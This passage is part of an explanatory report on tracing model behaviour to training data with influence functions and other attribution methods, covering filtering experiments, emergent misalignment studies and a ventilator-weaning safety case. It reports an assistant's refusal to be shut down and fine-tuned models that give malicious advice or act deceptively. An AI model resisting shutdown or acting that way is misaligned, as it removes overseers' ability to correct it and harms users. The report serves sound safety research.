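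A behaviour may also result from many weak influences. If 100,000 passages contribute equally to it, deleting 1,000 of them removes 1% of their combined influence, and the top 50 account for very little of it.

### Models with up to 52 billion parameters

Before 2023, the largest models anyone had studied with influence functions were image models with 300 million parameters. In *Studying Large Language Model Generalization with Influence Functions*, Roger Grosse and colleagues at the AI developer Anthropic extended the method to language models with up to 52 billion parameters, using EK-FAC to approximate the curvature of the loss.

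The other obstacle was calculating the training gradients. Doing so for every passage takes about as much computation as one pass of training, so scoring all the data for a model that saw it only once would take about as much as training the model again. Grosse and colleagues reduced the computation per query by using each passage's gradient for dozens of queries at a time. They also narrowed the candidates with TF-IDF, a keyword score that counts the words a passage shares with the query and gives rare words more weight.

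One query was an assistant's refusal to be shut down, in which it wrote that it would prefer to continue existing and learning. For a model with 810 million parameters, the 20 most influential passages shared short strings of words with the refusal but had little to do with its meaning. One was about a coalition government with "no right to continue existing". For the 52-billion-parameter model, the most influential passages shared few words with the refusal but had a related theme. In one, a spaceship's computer called Hal pleads with its crew to stay, and in another, a man struggles to survive in a desert.

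If the training passages that most influence a large model's output share few words with the query, a keyword filter such as TF-IDF may discard them before anyone calculates their influence.

A small share of the passages had far more influence than the rest, but total influence was spread over many passages, so typical behaviour did not seem to come from memorising a handful of them. Influence fell to almost zero when the key phrases appeared in the opposite order from the query. A passage that names a country and then its capital might therefore have almost no influence when the query names the capital first.

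These results are hypotheses about where the behaviour came from. The refusal came from a fine-tuned assistant, but Grosse and colleagues computed the scores for pretrained models, using only some of the layers and a fraction of the training data. They checked the scores against the proximal Bregman response, but left open how well that response captures what happens in training.

### Faster searches and agreement between methods

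Several newer methods avoid calculating a gradient for every candidate. Kachler, Sileo and Denis (2026), in *Influcoder*, train a small text model to imitate gradient-based rankings. They tested it on 10,000 conversations, 66 of them toxic. Influcoder scored 0.646 for area under the precision–recall curve, on which a perfect ranking would score 1 and a random one about 0.007. LESS, a gradient method, scored 0.659, and keyword search scored 0.292. Influcoder took about six minutes including setup, compared with 80 minutes for LESS. However, it performs significantly worse on data unlike the data it learnt from, which is a serious weakness for a safety team that may be looking for a source nobody expected.

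Another approach reverses the calculation. Berdoz, Lanzendörfer and colleagues (2026), in *Data Attribution in Large Language Models via Bidirectional Gradient Optimization*, briefly train one copy of the model towards a generated text and another away from it, and then look for the training passages whose loss differs most between the two copies. On a small model trained on Wikipedia, keyword search was better at finding the single most influential passage, while their method did better with lists of three or more. Retraining a model without their method's top passages also raised loss more than retraining without those chosen by other methods, but they tested this on only four generated texts.

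A fast method can serve as a filter for a slower one only if the two broadly agree. In *On Representational and Functional Alignment of Training Data Attribution Methods*, Schoenegger and Roth (2026) compared 12 methods from four families, which use gradients, the model's internal activity, similarity as measured by a separate text model, or word overlap. They fine-tuned seven open models of 0.6 to 8 billion parameters on five data sets and scored 1,000 documents for each combination. They tested whether one method's scores could predict which of two documents another method ranked higher.

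Guessing gives an accuracy of 0.5. Accuracy was consistently above 0.75 only when the two methods were in the same family. Across families, only word overlap paired with text similarity exceeded 0.65. Schoenegger and Roth therefore advise choosing a filter from the same family as the final method, which is a reason not to use keywords to select candidates for an influence function.

Even the gradient-based methods did not fully agree. Simple gradient similarity predicted the influence function's selections well, yet the average rank correlation between the two methods was negligible. The prediction test fits a separate coefficient for each query, which can be negative, so a method that ranks the documents in exactly the reverse order counts as a perfect predictor. Both results would follow if the two methods ranked documents in similar order for some queries and in roughly opposite order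 for others. A team that replaces one method with the other should check whether the order is reversed for each query, or it may remove the documents that counteract the behaviour.

### When removing the top-ranked data changes little

The most discouraging results come from Rosser and Lee, in *data filtering works a lot worse than you would expect* (July 2026). They fine-tuned the mid-trained version of OLMo 3 7B, an open model with seven billion parameters, on about 25,000 example conversations. They kept the original weights fixed and trained only a LoRA adapter, a small set of added weights. They then tried to remove seven behaviours, including bold formatting, politically liberal answers and telling users that their feelings are valid.

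For each behaviour, the researchers ranked the training conversations with EK-FAC, with a language model that read and scored each one, and with methods based on the model's internal activity. They removed the top 10% or 25%, retrained the model, and compared it with one retrained after removing the same number of conversations at random. Only refusals of harmful requests clearly fell more than they did after random removal. Removing the top 10% didn't make the model validate feelings any less, even though fewer than 0.2% of the conversations combined "valid" with a word such as "feeling".

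Rosser and Lee suspect that mid-training had already taught the model most of these behaviours as parts of an assistant's character, and that almost any fine-tuning data brings that character out. In support of this, fine-tuning on coding problems alone also produced the behaviours, except for the increase in refusals. Filtering worked somewhat better when they started from a version of the model without mid-training.

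Rosser and Lee also stripped the bold markup from training documents, but this did not reduce the use of bold. A reader commenting on their article reported that removing bold from "the right data" did reduce it in a quick replication. The reader measured a bold rate of 69% before fine-tuning, compared with 29% in the original, and warned that the replication could be wrong in subtle ways.

Removal worked much better in an experiment on grammar. In *Where's the Indirect Evidence?*, Dai, Zhou and colleagues (2026) trained models with 67 million parameters on 2.4 million Wikipedia sentences. For each of 15 grammatical patterns, they removed the 60,000 most influential sentences that did not contain the pattern itself, about 2.5% of the data, and retrained from scratch with the same starting parameters and data order.

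Removing the sentences chosen for a pattern lowered accuracy on new test sentences by more than removing random sentences of the same length and similar word frequency. This was true for all 15 patterns in all five models, with a median difference of about 12 percentage points and a range of 3 to 44. The effect was also specific to the pattern, since removing its sentences lowered accuracy on another pattern by a median of only 0.3 points.

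The contrast probably arises partly because Dai and colleagues removed sentences from all of their models' training data, while Rosser and Lee changed only the last stage of training. If filtering the fine-tuning data has no effect, a team should therefore test whether the model already shows the behaviour before fine-tuning.

Removing data from pretraining does not always work, perhaps because whole documents are removed. *Data Attribution Should Steer Pretraining* (Matlin, Chakraborty and colleagues, 2026) describes a 2025 experiment on toxic language by Zachary Coalson and others, which used a model with 160 million parameters and a billion tokens of web text. Dropping the most influential 10% of documents reduced toxicity by at most 10%. Dropping half reduced it by a third but made the model noticeably worse at predicting ordinary text. Coalson and others then kept the documents and suppressed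 what the model learnt from about 2% of the tokens, which cut toxicity to between a quarter and a tenth of its original level. Most of the text in a document with a toxic sentence is harmless, so deleting the whole document also discards useful text.

*Influence Functions for Preference Dataset Pruning* (2025) reports a more modest success. Removing harmful examples from the preference data raised the accuracy of a reward model, which scores answers during later training, by 1.5%.

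### Deleting, upweighting and rewriting

If deleting highly ranked examples fails to change a model's behaviour, the ranking may be wrong, or deletion may be a weak way to change the model. Luo, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *From Reweighting to Rewriting*, separated these possibilities by making different changes to the same examples. They studied abstention, or declining to answer a question that has no reliable answer. Their query consisted of 300 such questions with suitable replies.

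In one of the most supportive training examples, the assistant declined to give a social security number for Alice from Wonderland. In one of the most opposed, it confidently compared two pieces of music for a user who had asked whether it knew them. Luo and colleagues took 2.5% of the fine-tuning data from each end of the ranking. They deleted these examples, doubled their weight, or kept the questions and replaced the replies. After each change, they retrained four open models with the data in a fixed order. As a control, they made the same changes to random examples.

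Deleting and upweighting had small, unstable effects, sometimes in the wrong direction. Changing the weight did not help. Replacing the replies with abstentions worked much better. The table gives the share of unanswerable test questions on which each model abstained.

| Model | Original data | Random replies rewritten | Most supportive rewritten | Most opposed rewritten |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| OLMo2-1B | 35% | 39% | 43% | 49% |
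| Qwen3.5-2B | 48% | 48% | 56% | 63% |
| Gemma3-4B | 42% | 47% | 63% | 49% |
| OLMo2-7B | 47% | 50% | 60% | 63% |

Seven of the eight influence-based selections beat the random selection by at least four points. The exception is Gemma3-4B, where rewriting the most opposed examples gained only two points. Precision, the share of abstentions that were justified, fell. For OLMo2-7B it went from 77% to 71% or 68%, depending on the selection.

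Luo and colleagues then repeated the experiment on OLMo2-7B with refusals of harmful requests. The scores below are for one of their tests, WJB-Harmful, where a higher score means a safer model. The unchanged model scored 0.792.

| Change | Most supportive of refusal | Most opposed to refusal | Random |
|---|---|---|---|
| Rewrite as refusals | 0.880 | 0.831 | 0.795 |
| Rewrite as compliance | 0.334 | 0.471 | 0.346 |
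| Double the weight | 0.779 | 0.784 | 0.793 |
| Delete | 0.784 | 0.784 | 0.763 |

Deleting the examples that support refusal gave the same score as deleting those that oppose it, although the first should have made the model less safe and the second safer. Deleting random examples changed the score more than either. Rewriting random replies as compliance reduced safety about as much as rewriting the most supportive ones. The choice of examples mattered more on another test, HarmBench, where the score fell from 0.841 to 0.416 for the most supportive examples and to 0.631 for random ones.

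Rewriting the most supportive replies as refusals made the model refuse more often, but it also cut the XSTest score by about half, from 0.516 to 0.252. XSTest includes harmless requests that sound dangerous.

Removing an unwanted behaviour by rewriting replies does not show that the original replies caused it, because the model learns something from the new replies that it did not learn from the old ones. Matlin and colleagues make the general point that removing, reweighting and replacing data are different counterfactual changes, so an estimate for one does not justify another. A team can use influence scores to choose which replies to rewrite, but it should describe the result as a repair rather than as proof of the cause.

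### Harmful behaviour from fine-tuning data

Harmful training data is easiest to trace when it is concentrated and differs from the rest of the data. *Where Did It Go Wrong?* (2025) fine-tuned three models on 250 harmful examples mixed with 4,750 harmless ones. Given a harmful answer, a method called RepT identified the harmful examples with almost perfect precision. According to the paper, the size of a language model's gradient also depends heavily on the length of the text, which can distort rankings based on gradients.

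Emergent misalignment is harder to trace because the harmful answers are on a different subject from the data that causes them. *Follow the Gradient* (2026) recounts the original finding that models fine-tuned to write insecure code also gave malicious advice and acted deceptively in unrelated conversations. The effect did not occur with secure code, or with insecure code presented as teaching material.

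Rosser and Lee used this effect to test their methods on a case with a known answer. They mixed 6,000 examples of risky financial advice with 6,000 harmless conversations, removed the 6,000 highest-scoring examples from the mixture and retrained the model. The last column gives the share of 800 answers that were misaligned.

| Method of choosing what to remove | Financial examples removed | Harmless examples removed | Misaligned answers |
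|---|---|---|---|
| Nothing removed | 0 | 0 | 18.72% |
| Random | 3,019 | 2,981 | 13.94% |
| EK-FAC | 4,249 | 1,751 | 12.15% |
| Similarity of internal activity | 4,058 | 1,942 | 6.14% |
| Probe (a classifier of internal activity) | 4,583 | 1,417 | 2.65% |
| Language model as judge | 5,837 | 163 | 0.00% |

With 800 answers, the difference between EK-FAC and random removal could be due to chance. The simplest method, having a language model read every example, worked best. EK-FAC removed more of the financial examples than the activity method, but the resulting model gave twice as many misaligned answers, so it matters which bad examples remain. *Concept Influence* reports a similar advantage for methods that use a model's internal concepts. On four misalignment data sets with Qwen2.5-7B, its concept-based method performed best, though simpler approximations often did about as well as influence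 functions.

A judge that only separates good examples from bad is less useful when all the data is bad. Paulo and colleagues studied this case with 5,900 examples of harmful career advice and a fine-tuned version of OLMo 3 7B. They repeated each experiment 12 times, with four starting points and three data orders. The resulting models gave misaligned answers about 45% of the time, and removing a random 20% of the examples barely changed this. Removing the most influential 20% lowered the rate to about 40%, while removing the least influential 20% raised it to almost 55%.

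Paulo and colleagues compared the influence scores with WildGuard, a classifier that detects harmful text. Removing the examples WildGuard rated most harmful had no significant effect, and removing those it rated least harmful raised the misalignment rate only to about 47%. The influence scores were also informative in the middle of the ranking. When they ranked the data by influence and trained a separate model on each tenth, misalignment generally rose with influence. Compared with a model trained on a random tenth, the rate was about 20 percentage points lower for the lowest tenth and 20 points higher for the highest.

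A fall from 45% to 40% is only a small improvement. In the same experiment, training on a random 5% of the bad advice, about 295 examples, produced at least as much misalignment as training on all of it. Deleting most of a harmful data set may therefore achieve little, and deleting its weaker examples may make the model worse. The scores worked best for the model that produced them and transferred only partly to other models.

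Removing parts of each example can have a much larger effect. In *TAME*, Masud and Parvez (2026) measured how much fine-tuning had raised the probability of each token in flawed medical answers. They then fine-tuned new models, leaving the highest-scoring tokens out of the loss. Misalignment fell by a factor of 23 in a Llama model and 36 in a Qwen model, while leaving out as many random tokens had no effect. In Llama, the highest-scoring tokens seemed to reflect how confidently the answers were phrased more than their medical vocabulary.

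Vetter, Kaczér and colleagues (2026), in *Data Attribution of Emergent Misalignment with Persona Features*, looked for an origin of emergent misalignment in pretraining. In four open models, they identified patterns of internal activity that misaligned fine-tuning strengthens, such as patterns for sarcasm and deception. Directly strengthening a single pattern caused an aligned model to give misaligned answers as much as 62% of the time. They then searched a million web documents for text connected with these patterns and found stories about villains and domination. Fine-tuning on those documents did not reliably cause misalignment, but fine-tuning on artificial questions and answers with the same content did. Finding a plausible source is therefore not enough to explain the misalignment, because the format of the training material also matters.

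### The cost of checking

For language models, scoring training examples takes far less compute than retraining. Rosser and Lee scored their 25,000 conversations with EK-FAC in about two hours on eight graphics processors, or 16 GPU-hours. Dai and colleagues spent about 5,700 GPU-hours retraining 270 models with only 67 million parameters each. Repeating those runs on the same small corpus with models a hundred times as large would take very roughly 570,000 GPU-hours.

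The best-controlled studies concern short fine-tuning runs because these are practical to repeat. Paulo and colleagues could do 12 runs per condition because each was a single pass over fewer than 6,000 examples and changed only an adapter. Pretraining a 52-billion-parameter model that many times would be too expensive.

A smaller model could stand in for the large one, but the evidence is mixed. Dai and colleagues cite research showing that training data tends to affect small and large models in correlated ways. Yet the training examples that influenced the refusal to be shut down were quite different at 810 million and 52 billion parameters. A small model therefore seems a better substitute when it clearly shows the behaviour itself.

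Another option is to train the model for one more step on the top-ranked passages and measure how much the probability of the generated text changes. Berdoz and colleagues used this as their main test. It takes very little computation, but it measures the effect of seeing the passages again rather than the effect of never having seen them. Their version also ignores the direction of the change, so a passage that makes the text less likely counts as much as one that makes it more likely.

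### Who has the training data

An outside assessor usually cannot trace a commercial model's behaviour to its training examples, because computing influence scores requires the training data as well as the parameters. Most developers who publish their models' parameters, including those of Llama and DeepSeek, still keep the training data private. An assessor can fine-tune such a model and trace behaviour to the fine-tuning data, but cannot trace what the model learnt earlier. Searching a public collection of web text, as Vetter and colleagues did, can suggest the kind of material involved, but cannot establish that a particular document was in a private training set.

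Researchers can investigate much more when a model's training data is open, as it is for OLMo and Nvidia's Nemotron 3. Rosser and Lee checked OLMo 3's earlier training data and found that the mid-training data already contained Tulu-3, a collection of conversations from which its developers had drawn the fine-tuning data. This explained to them why filtering the fine-tuning data did so little. Without the earlier data, they would have seen only that filtering had done little. Open data can still contain formatting errors, wrong tags and false information, so an assessor has to inspect the documents as well as the scores.

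For a closed model, the assessor depends on the developer's account. A claim that a behaviour came from certain training data is hard to judge unless the developer states which answers it traced, which training stages it searched and how it narrowed the candidate documents. The assessor also needs the results of retraining without that data and of the random control. If the developer cannot release the data, it could run a search and a random control that the assessor specifies, and let the assessor read the top-ranked documents at the developer's premises.

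## Using the findings in a safety argument

After a team has traced a fault, repaired the data and retrained the model, it still has to decide what it can claim in the safety case. A claim about a whole system may rest on a finding about a few training examples, with several steps of argument in between. Each step can look reasonable even when the finding is too weak to support the final claim. A published case from intensive care is a good test of this because it includes every step.

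### Predicting when a patient can come off a ventilator

Yan Jia, John McDermid, Tom Lawton and Ibrahim Habli build a partial safety argument in *The Role of Explainability in Assuring Safety of Machine Learning in Healthcare*. It concerns a neural network that advises intensive-care doctors on when to remove a patient's breathing tube. The tube carries air from a ventilator into the windpipe of a patient who cannot breathe unaided. Doctors who remove it too early may have to put it back, sometimes urgently, while removing it too late prolongs the patient's discomfort and risk of complications such as pneumonia. The safety requirement is that "prediction of readiness for extubation is timely", where extubation means removing the tube.

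The researchers used MIMIC-III, a free database of patient records from a Boston hospital. Their convolutional network uses 25 features, including age, heart rate, sedation and ventilator settings, to predict whether a patient will be ready for extubation in the next hour. They chose this type of network because it performed best. Its area under the ROC curve, the probability that a model ranks a random positive case above a random negative one, was 0.923, compared with 0.827 for logistic regression, the next best model.

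They also had to decide whether to train on patients whose extubation had failed, meaning they needed the tube again within 48 hours. The causes of failure are complex, but one may be that doctors removed the tube too soon. In that case, a network trained on these patients' records would learn to recommend extubation too soon as well. The researchers therefore trained one network without these patients and another with them, and the two differed only slightly in accuracy.

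They then randomly picked a test patient on whom the networks disagreed. This patient needed to stay on the ventilator. The network trained without the failed extubations predicted this correctly, while the other predicted that the patient was ready to come off it. Using Koh and Liang's influence functions, the researchers ranked the training examples by their effect on this patient's prediction. Three of the 15 most harmful examples came from patients whose extubation had failed. Among the most influential examples from this group, more were harmful than helpful. The researchers concluded that including the group could make the network predict readiness wrongly, so they took the network trained without it forward to verification.

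### From one patient to the top claim

The researchers present their argument in Goal Structuring Notation, a way of drawing a safety argument as a tree with the main claim at the top and the evidence at the bottom.

| Element | Symbol | Meaning | Example from the ventilator argument |
|---|---|---|---|
| Goal (G) | Rectangle | A claim that needs support | G0: the model meets the timely extubation requirement |
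| Strategy (S) | Parallelogram | How a claim divides into smaller ones | S1: argue over the phases of development |
| Solution (Sn) | Circle | A reference to evidence | Sn2: the influence results |
| Context (C) | Rounded rectangle | Information that fixes what a claim means | C2: the wording of the safety requirement |
| Undeveloped element | Diamond under a symbol | An argument that is still incomplete | G1: the data is suitable |

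From the bottom up, the influence results contribute to the main claim as follows:

1. Sn2, the influence results, supports G15, which claims that the choice of trained model respects the safety requirement.
2. G15 partly supports G3, which claims that model learning as a whole reflects the safety requirement.
3. Strategy S1 combines G3 with three other goals. G1 covers the data, G2 the choice of algorithm, and G4 verification and validation.
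4. Together, these four goals support G0, the claim that the model meets its safety requirement.

The first step is the weakest because Sn2 concerns the loss on one patient, whereas G15 concerns a requirement about timing for all patients. "Timely" also has no number attached, so it is unclear what result would count against G15. High accuracy on hourly records would not show that the network is timely. If a patient spends 100 hours on the ventilator and is ready to come off it only for the last ten, a network that never signals readiness is right for 90 of the 100 hours. A usable requirement would limit how often the network signals readiness too early and how many hours late the signal may be.

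Sn2 is also oddly placed in the argument. It is evidence for excluding a group of patients, which is a decision about data, but it supports a goal about model learning. The goal about data, G1, is that the data is conformant, complete, accurate, balanced and relevant. The researchers left G1 undeveloped because the paper does not cover data management in detail. Placing the exclusion under G1 would have raised the obvious question of whether the data is still complete without these patients.

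The researchers say G3 needs more evidence, for instance that they chose suitable training settings. They also say the argument as a whole doesn't justify using the network on patients, which would often require clinical trials as well. They conclude that explanation methods are valuable for safety assurance but cannot assure safety on their own. A separate claim, G9, is that the network is robust. For one patient, at least five features had to change before the prediction did, but the researchers mark G9 as incomplete because this is a single case. The influence results also come from a single case, but the researchers don't give this as a reason why G3 is incomplete.

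### Testing the step from evidence to exclusion

The choice of patient makes the influence results hard to interpret. The network misclassified this patient when its training data included the failed extubations and was correct when it did not. Unless randomness in training caused the difference, the failed extubations as a group must have harmed this prediction on balance, so it is unsurprising that more of them scored as harmful. If the researchers had picked a patient whom only the network trained with the failed extubations classified correctly, the same analysis would probably have shown the group to be helpful.

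There may have been many such patients. Each network gives one of two answers, so when they disagree, exactly one is right. A small difference in accuracy means either that the networks rarely disagreed or that each was right about equally often when they did. Suppose they disagreed on 60 of 1,000 test cases, and leaving out the group corrected 35 errors but introduced 25. Accuracy would rise by one percentage point, but a randomly chosen disagreement would have a 42% chance of favouring keeping the group. Even if the networks were equally good, a split at least as uneven as 35 to 25 would occur about a quarter of the time.

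Three harmful examples out of 15 are also hard to interpret without knowing the group's share of the training data. The ventilator paper does not give this figure, but *Prediction of Weaning from Mechanical Ventilation using Convolutional Neural Networks* (Jia, Kaul and colleagues, 2021) describes the patients in detail. Of 2,685 adults with usable records, 249 (9.3%) had a failed extubation. Leaving out the 137 patients who were on a ventilator for less than eight hours, as that study did, raises the share to 9.8%.

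However, the training examples are hourly records, so the group's share of the examples depends on how long its patients were on the ventilator. The table shows the chance that 15 records drawn at random include three or more from the group.

| Hours per patient in the group, compared with other patients | Group's share of the records | Chance of three or more in 15 |
|---|---|---|
| Half as many | 5.1% | 4% |
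| The same | 9.8% | 18% |
| Twice as many | 17.8% | 52% |

Patients who need the tube again probably spend longer on the ventilator, so the last row is more realistic than the first. The calculation also treats the 15 records as independent, although one patient's neighbouring hours are very similar. Jia and colleagues filled many gaps by copying the previous value, which makes those hours even more similar. If the 15 consisted of five runs of three neighbouring hours, a group with 9.8% of the records would have a 40% chance of supplying at least one whole run. Finding three of the group's records among the 15 is therefore weak evidence that the group is unusually harmful.

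The second result, that more of the group's influential records were harmful than helpful, needs a comparison between "ready" records from failed extubations and "ready" records from successful ones. The network wrongly predicted readiness, and any training record labelled "ready" tends to push it towards that answer for similar patients, even if the extubation succeeded. If both sets of records are equally harmful to this prediction, the scores give no reason to remove only those from failed extubations.

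The exclusion may still be right. The clinical reason for it is plausible, and Jia and colleagues had already given it in 2021 when they left out the same kind of patient. Three of the ventilator paper's four authors also worked on that study, so the influence analysis looks more like a check on an existing choice than the source of a new one. A check adds confidence only if it could have produced evidence against the choice, and the way the researchers picked the patient made that unlikely.

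A stronger check would use all the disagreements, in both directions, and train each version several times. It would also compare excluding the group with removing 249 patients at random. The two existing networks allow another check without more training. For each test patient, the sum of the group's influence scores predicts how the loss should change without the group, and the difference in loss between the networks gives the actual change. If the predicted and actual changes do not agree across the test patients, the scores are a poor basis for the decision.

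### The patients left out

A hospital cannot exclude these patients when it uses the network, because nobody knows whose extubation will fail until the tube is out. They are also not rare, as Jia and colleagues cite studies in which up to 25% of patients needed the tube again.

Leaving patients whose extubation failed out of the test data hides the most dangerous errors. The 2021 study removed these patients before it divided the data, so its reported accuracy of 86% doesn't measure how the network performs on them. Suppose that a hospital uses such a network on 1,000 patients, of whom 98 would have a failed extubation. In the hour before doctors plan to remove the tube, the network signals readiness for 90% of the patients who will succeed and 80% of those who will fail. It therefore gives 812 correct signals and 78 premature ones. A test that leaves out the failures would count the 812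 correct signals but none of the premature ones.

Excluding the patients from training might still be right, but the team has other options. It could remove only the hours just before the failed extubation, when the label "ready" is doubtful, and keep the earlier hours, when the patient clearly needed the ventilator. It could instead relabel the doubtful hours as "not ready", although some of those labels would be wrong, since not every failure means that the tube came out too soon.

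The third alternative is a separate model that predicts failure. In *An artificial neural network model for predicting successful extubation in intensive care*, Hsieh, Hsieh and colleagues trained a network on 37 risk factors to predict which planned extubations would fail. Extubation failed in 185 of their 3,602 patients (5.1%). A model that always predicted success would be right for almost 95% of these patients, so overall accuracy is a poor measure for this task as well.

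Whichever option the team chooses for training, the verification data should include patients whose extubation failed. Setting aside a tenth of the 249 would provide about 25 patients. If the network wrongly classified five of them as ready, the estimated error rate would be 20%, with a 95% confidence interval from about 7% to 41%. That is too imprecise for most safety claims, so the team would need data on patients from more hospitals.

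The 2021 study excluded other admissions besides failed extubations. It began with 8,860 hospital admissions and removed about 1,500, nearly all because the patient was not successfully discharged. It removed another 4,643 because some of the 25 features were missing or wrong. After all exclusions, 2,299 admissions remained, 26% of the original. A safety argument should state these limits in a context element beside the main claim. The context elements in the ventilator argument describe the type of model, the safety requirement and the development process, but not the patients or the hospital.

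### Influence findings in AMLAS's argument patterns

AMLAS provides argument patterns in the same notation, which teams fill in with their own claims and evidence. Teams use its data pattern to argue that the data for development, testing and verification is sufficient, meaning that the data requirements are good enough to make a safe model possible and that the data meets them. Influence findings can be relevant to both parts of this claim.

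Hawkins and colleagues divide the data requirements into four kinds. The table shows where findings like those in the earlier examples would fit.

| Kind of requirement | What it asks of the data | Finding that bears on it |
|---|---|---|
| Relevance | The data matches the setting in which the model will work | Harmful records come from before a change in treatment |
| Completeness | The data covers the expected range of conditions | The detector misses children, and the training data has none |
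| Accuracy | Labels and measurements are correct | Harmful images contain unlabelled pedestrians |
| Balance | The distribution of cases suits the task | Most rulers appear beside one type of mole |

When a finding shows that the data doesn't meet a stated requirement, the team either repairs the data or explains in its validation results why the discrepancy is acceptable. A finding may also show that a requirement is missing. Hawkins and colleagues describe a model for detecting acute kidney failure whose training data was 93.6% male. They conclude that its developers should have specified a balance between the sexes. Without such a requirement, unsuitable data could pass every check.

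The team records its decisions about collecting and processing data in the data generation log. For an exclusion like the one in the ventilator case, the log should include the number of patients removed, the reason, and the expected effect on patients like them. Hawkins and colleagues note that data alone cannot guarantee a safe model, so even a complete data argument supports only part of the safety case.

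AMLAS's learning pattern is an argument that the team developed the model properly. One branch covers the results on internal test data, and the other covers the type of model, its settings and the development process. An influence investigation fits best under the development process, with the model development log as evidence. It can show that the team looked for the cause of a failure and had a reason for the change it made. The pattern relies on test results, not the investigation, to show that the new model meets its requirements.

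Influence findings can also help the verification team choose what to test. Hawkins and colleagues ask testers to examine conditions already known to cause problems. If the developers have traced missed pedestrians to badly labelled dusk images, they can tell the testers to include many dusk scenes, as long as the testers choose the images themselves and don't show them to the developers.

With these patterns, the single claim in G15 could become three narrower ones:

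| Claim | Evidence it needs |
|---|---|
| Records just before a failed extubation often carry a doubtful "ready" label | Doctors review a random sample of them, mixed with records from successful extubations |
| Leaving out these records makes premature signals less frequent | Several networks trained with and without them, compared with random removals |
| The chosen network signals readiness too early for no more than a stated share of patients | Verification data that includes patients whose extubation failed |

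The first claim belongs in the data argument, the second in the learning argument and the third in the verification argument. If the second claim turned out to be false, the first could still be true, and the team would know which part of its reasoning had failed.

### A repaired fault and the faults that remain

After a well-run investigation, a team can claim that it found a particular fault, that the fault contributed to particular errors, and that repairing it made those errors less frequent. The team cannot claim that no faults remain, because an influence analysis starts from failures already observed and gives no information about faults that haven't yet caused an observed failure. The table applies this to the pedestrian detector.

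| Claim in the safety case | Can an influence investigation support it? |
|---|---|
| These 40 training images contain unlabelled pedestrians | Yes, once people have inspected the images |
| The missing labels made the detector miss people at dusk | Yes, if correcting them and retraining reduces those misses by more than a control does |
| The training data has few other missing labels | No, this needs a random sample of all the images |
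| The repaired detector meets its safety requirement | No, this needs fresh verification results |
| The detector has no other dangerous faults | No, and testing cannot prove it either |

*Reliability Assessment and Safety Arguments for Machine Learning Components in System Assurance* (Dong, Huang and colleagues, 2021) distinguishes two kinds of testing that support different claims. Debug testing is meant to find as many failures as possible, and assessment testing estimates how often the system will fail in use. Influence analysis belongs with debug testing. The number of faults found is not a measure of reliability, because a high number may mean that the team searched well or that the model was poor to begin with.

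A successful repair can also leave the model short of its requirement. Suppose a detector misses 8% of pedestrians and the limit is 7%. If the team removes a fault that causes a tenth of the misses, the rate falls to 7.2%, which is still above the limit.

Dong and colleagues estimate reliability using an operational profile, which describes how often each kind of input occurs in use. Without one, a test result can be misleading. Suppose a detector misses 2% of pedestrians by day and 30% at dusk. If 1% of the test images show dusk, the measured miss rate is about 2.3%. If 10% of pedestrians on the road appear at dusk, the actual rate is 4.8%. If the influence investigation identifies dusk as a condition with its own cause of failure, the team also knows to measure dusk separately and find out how common it is.

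Burton similarly argues, in general terms, that a convincing safety case needs evidence about the causes and types of error as well as a measured failure rate. The measured rate depends on how often the test data contains the conditions that trigger failures, and nobody knows the true frequency of these conditions in a complex setting such as a public road. In his account of failure, limitations in the training data can produce a weakness in the model, certain inputs turn this weakness into an error, and the error leads to an unsafe action if later checks in the system do not catch it.

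An influence investigation can provide evidence about the link between the training data and the weakness. The later links, from the weakness to an accident, need separate evidence. For example, if a radar also detects pedestrians, a missed person in the camera image may not lead to a collision. A repaired training set is therefore not enough to prove that there will be fewer collisions.

The decision to accept the remaining risk also needs justification. McDermid and colleagues point out that explanation methods describe how a model produces its outputs but don't give good reasons to rely on it. Those reasons have to come from the people who chose the data, the model and the acceptable level of risk. These people can use a record of influence scores to help explain a decision, but they remain responsible for it.

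### What an assessor should see

The two main accounts of explanation in safety assurance differ slightly on who needs influential examples. McDermid and colleagues include them among the methods that could help a regulator decide whether to approve a system. *The Role of Explainability in Assuring Safety of Machine Learning in Healthcare*, by some of the same authors, lists only developers as the audience. An assessor probably has little use for a ranked list of training examples by itself. But if a safety case relies on influence findings, the assessor needs enough material to judge how the team reached them.

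| Material | What the assessor should check | The ventilator case |
|---|---|---|
| The plan | Its date, how the team chose the errors to trace, and what result would have led to no change | One test patient, chosen because two networks disagreed |
| Method checks | Whether the scores agree with retraining for this model, with several seeds and a random control | The paper reports no comparison of scores with retraining |
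| Reviewed examples | The examples themselves, the reviewers' judgements, and how common the suspected fault is in the whole data set | Three of 15 harmful examples, without the group's share of the data |
| Data versions | The data before and after the repair, the reason for each change, and which version produced the released model | Patient numbers appear in the 2021 study, whose code is public |
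| Results by subgroup | Performance after retraining, on verification data that nobody used for the repair, including groups the repair may have harmed | The 2021 test data contained no failed extubations |

The data versions matter because influence scores apply only to the model they were calculated for. In the ventilator case, the scores came from the network trained with the failed extubations, but the other network was chosen. The scores are reasonable evidence for that choice, but they do not explain how the chosen network makes its predictions. The ventilator paper advises developers to regenerate explanations whenever they update a model. An assessor should therefore look for version numbers on both the scores and the data.

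The assessor should also ask how the reviewers settled disagreements over the examples they reviewed. Hawkins and colleagues cite a study in which three eye specialists labelled retinal images. The model made 30% fewer errors when the researchers replaced majority votes with labels the same specialists settled by adjudication. If the original labels were majority votes, a second majority vote might repeat the same mistakes.

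The results by subgroup should cover more than the group where the team found the fault, because a repair to dusk images could make the pedestrian detector worse in fog. The safety case should give the number of cases in each group, since a percentage from 25 patients is much less certain than one from 2,500. It should also state the limits the team set before testing, so the assessor can see whether each group passed.

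Hawkins and colleagues recommend making verification more independent of development for more critical models. For a medical model, this might mean verification data from other hospitals and a test team from another organisation. This independence would be especially important if a British hospital wanted to use a network trained on the Boston records. Hospitals differ in their patients, equipment and rules for removing the tube, so an exclusion that helped in Boston might not help elsewhere.

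The assessor can check the findings without repeating the whole investigation. An independent expert could review a few examples from the list and a few random ones to test whether the reported faults are real. For the main claim, the assessor could ask the team to repeat one retraining comparison with a new seed. If the effect reverses, it is too uncertain to support the claim.

### What standards and the law require

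Regulators ask for suitable data and adequate test results, but they generally let the developer choose how to find faults. *The Role of Explainability in Assuring Safety of Machine Learning in Healthcare* combines proposals from the US Food and Drug Administration (FDA) and an international forum of medical-device regulators into three objectives for checking a model. The model must perform well, the software must be correct and repeatable, and the outputs must make clinical sense. The researchers use influential examples earlier, while training the model, and not for any of these three objectives.

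In its January 2025 draft guidance on AI-enabled devices, the FDA asks manufacturers to describe how they collected and labelled their data, how well the data represent the intended patients, and how the device performs in different subgroups. The guidance does not require influence analysis for approval, but a manufacturer could use influence findings to explain why it corrected labels or collected more data.

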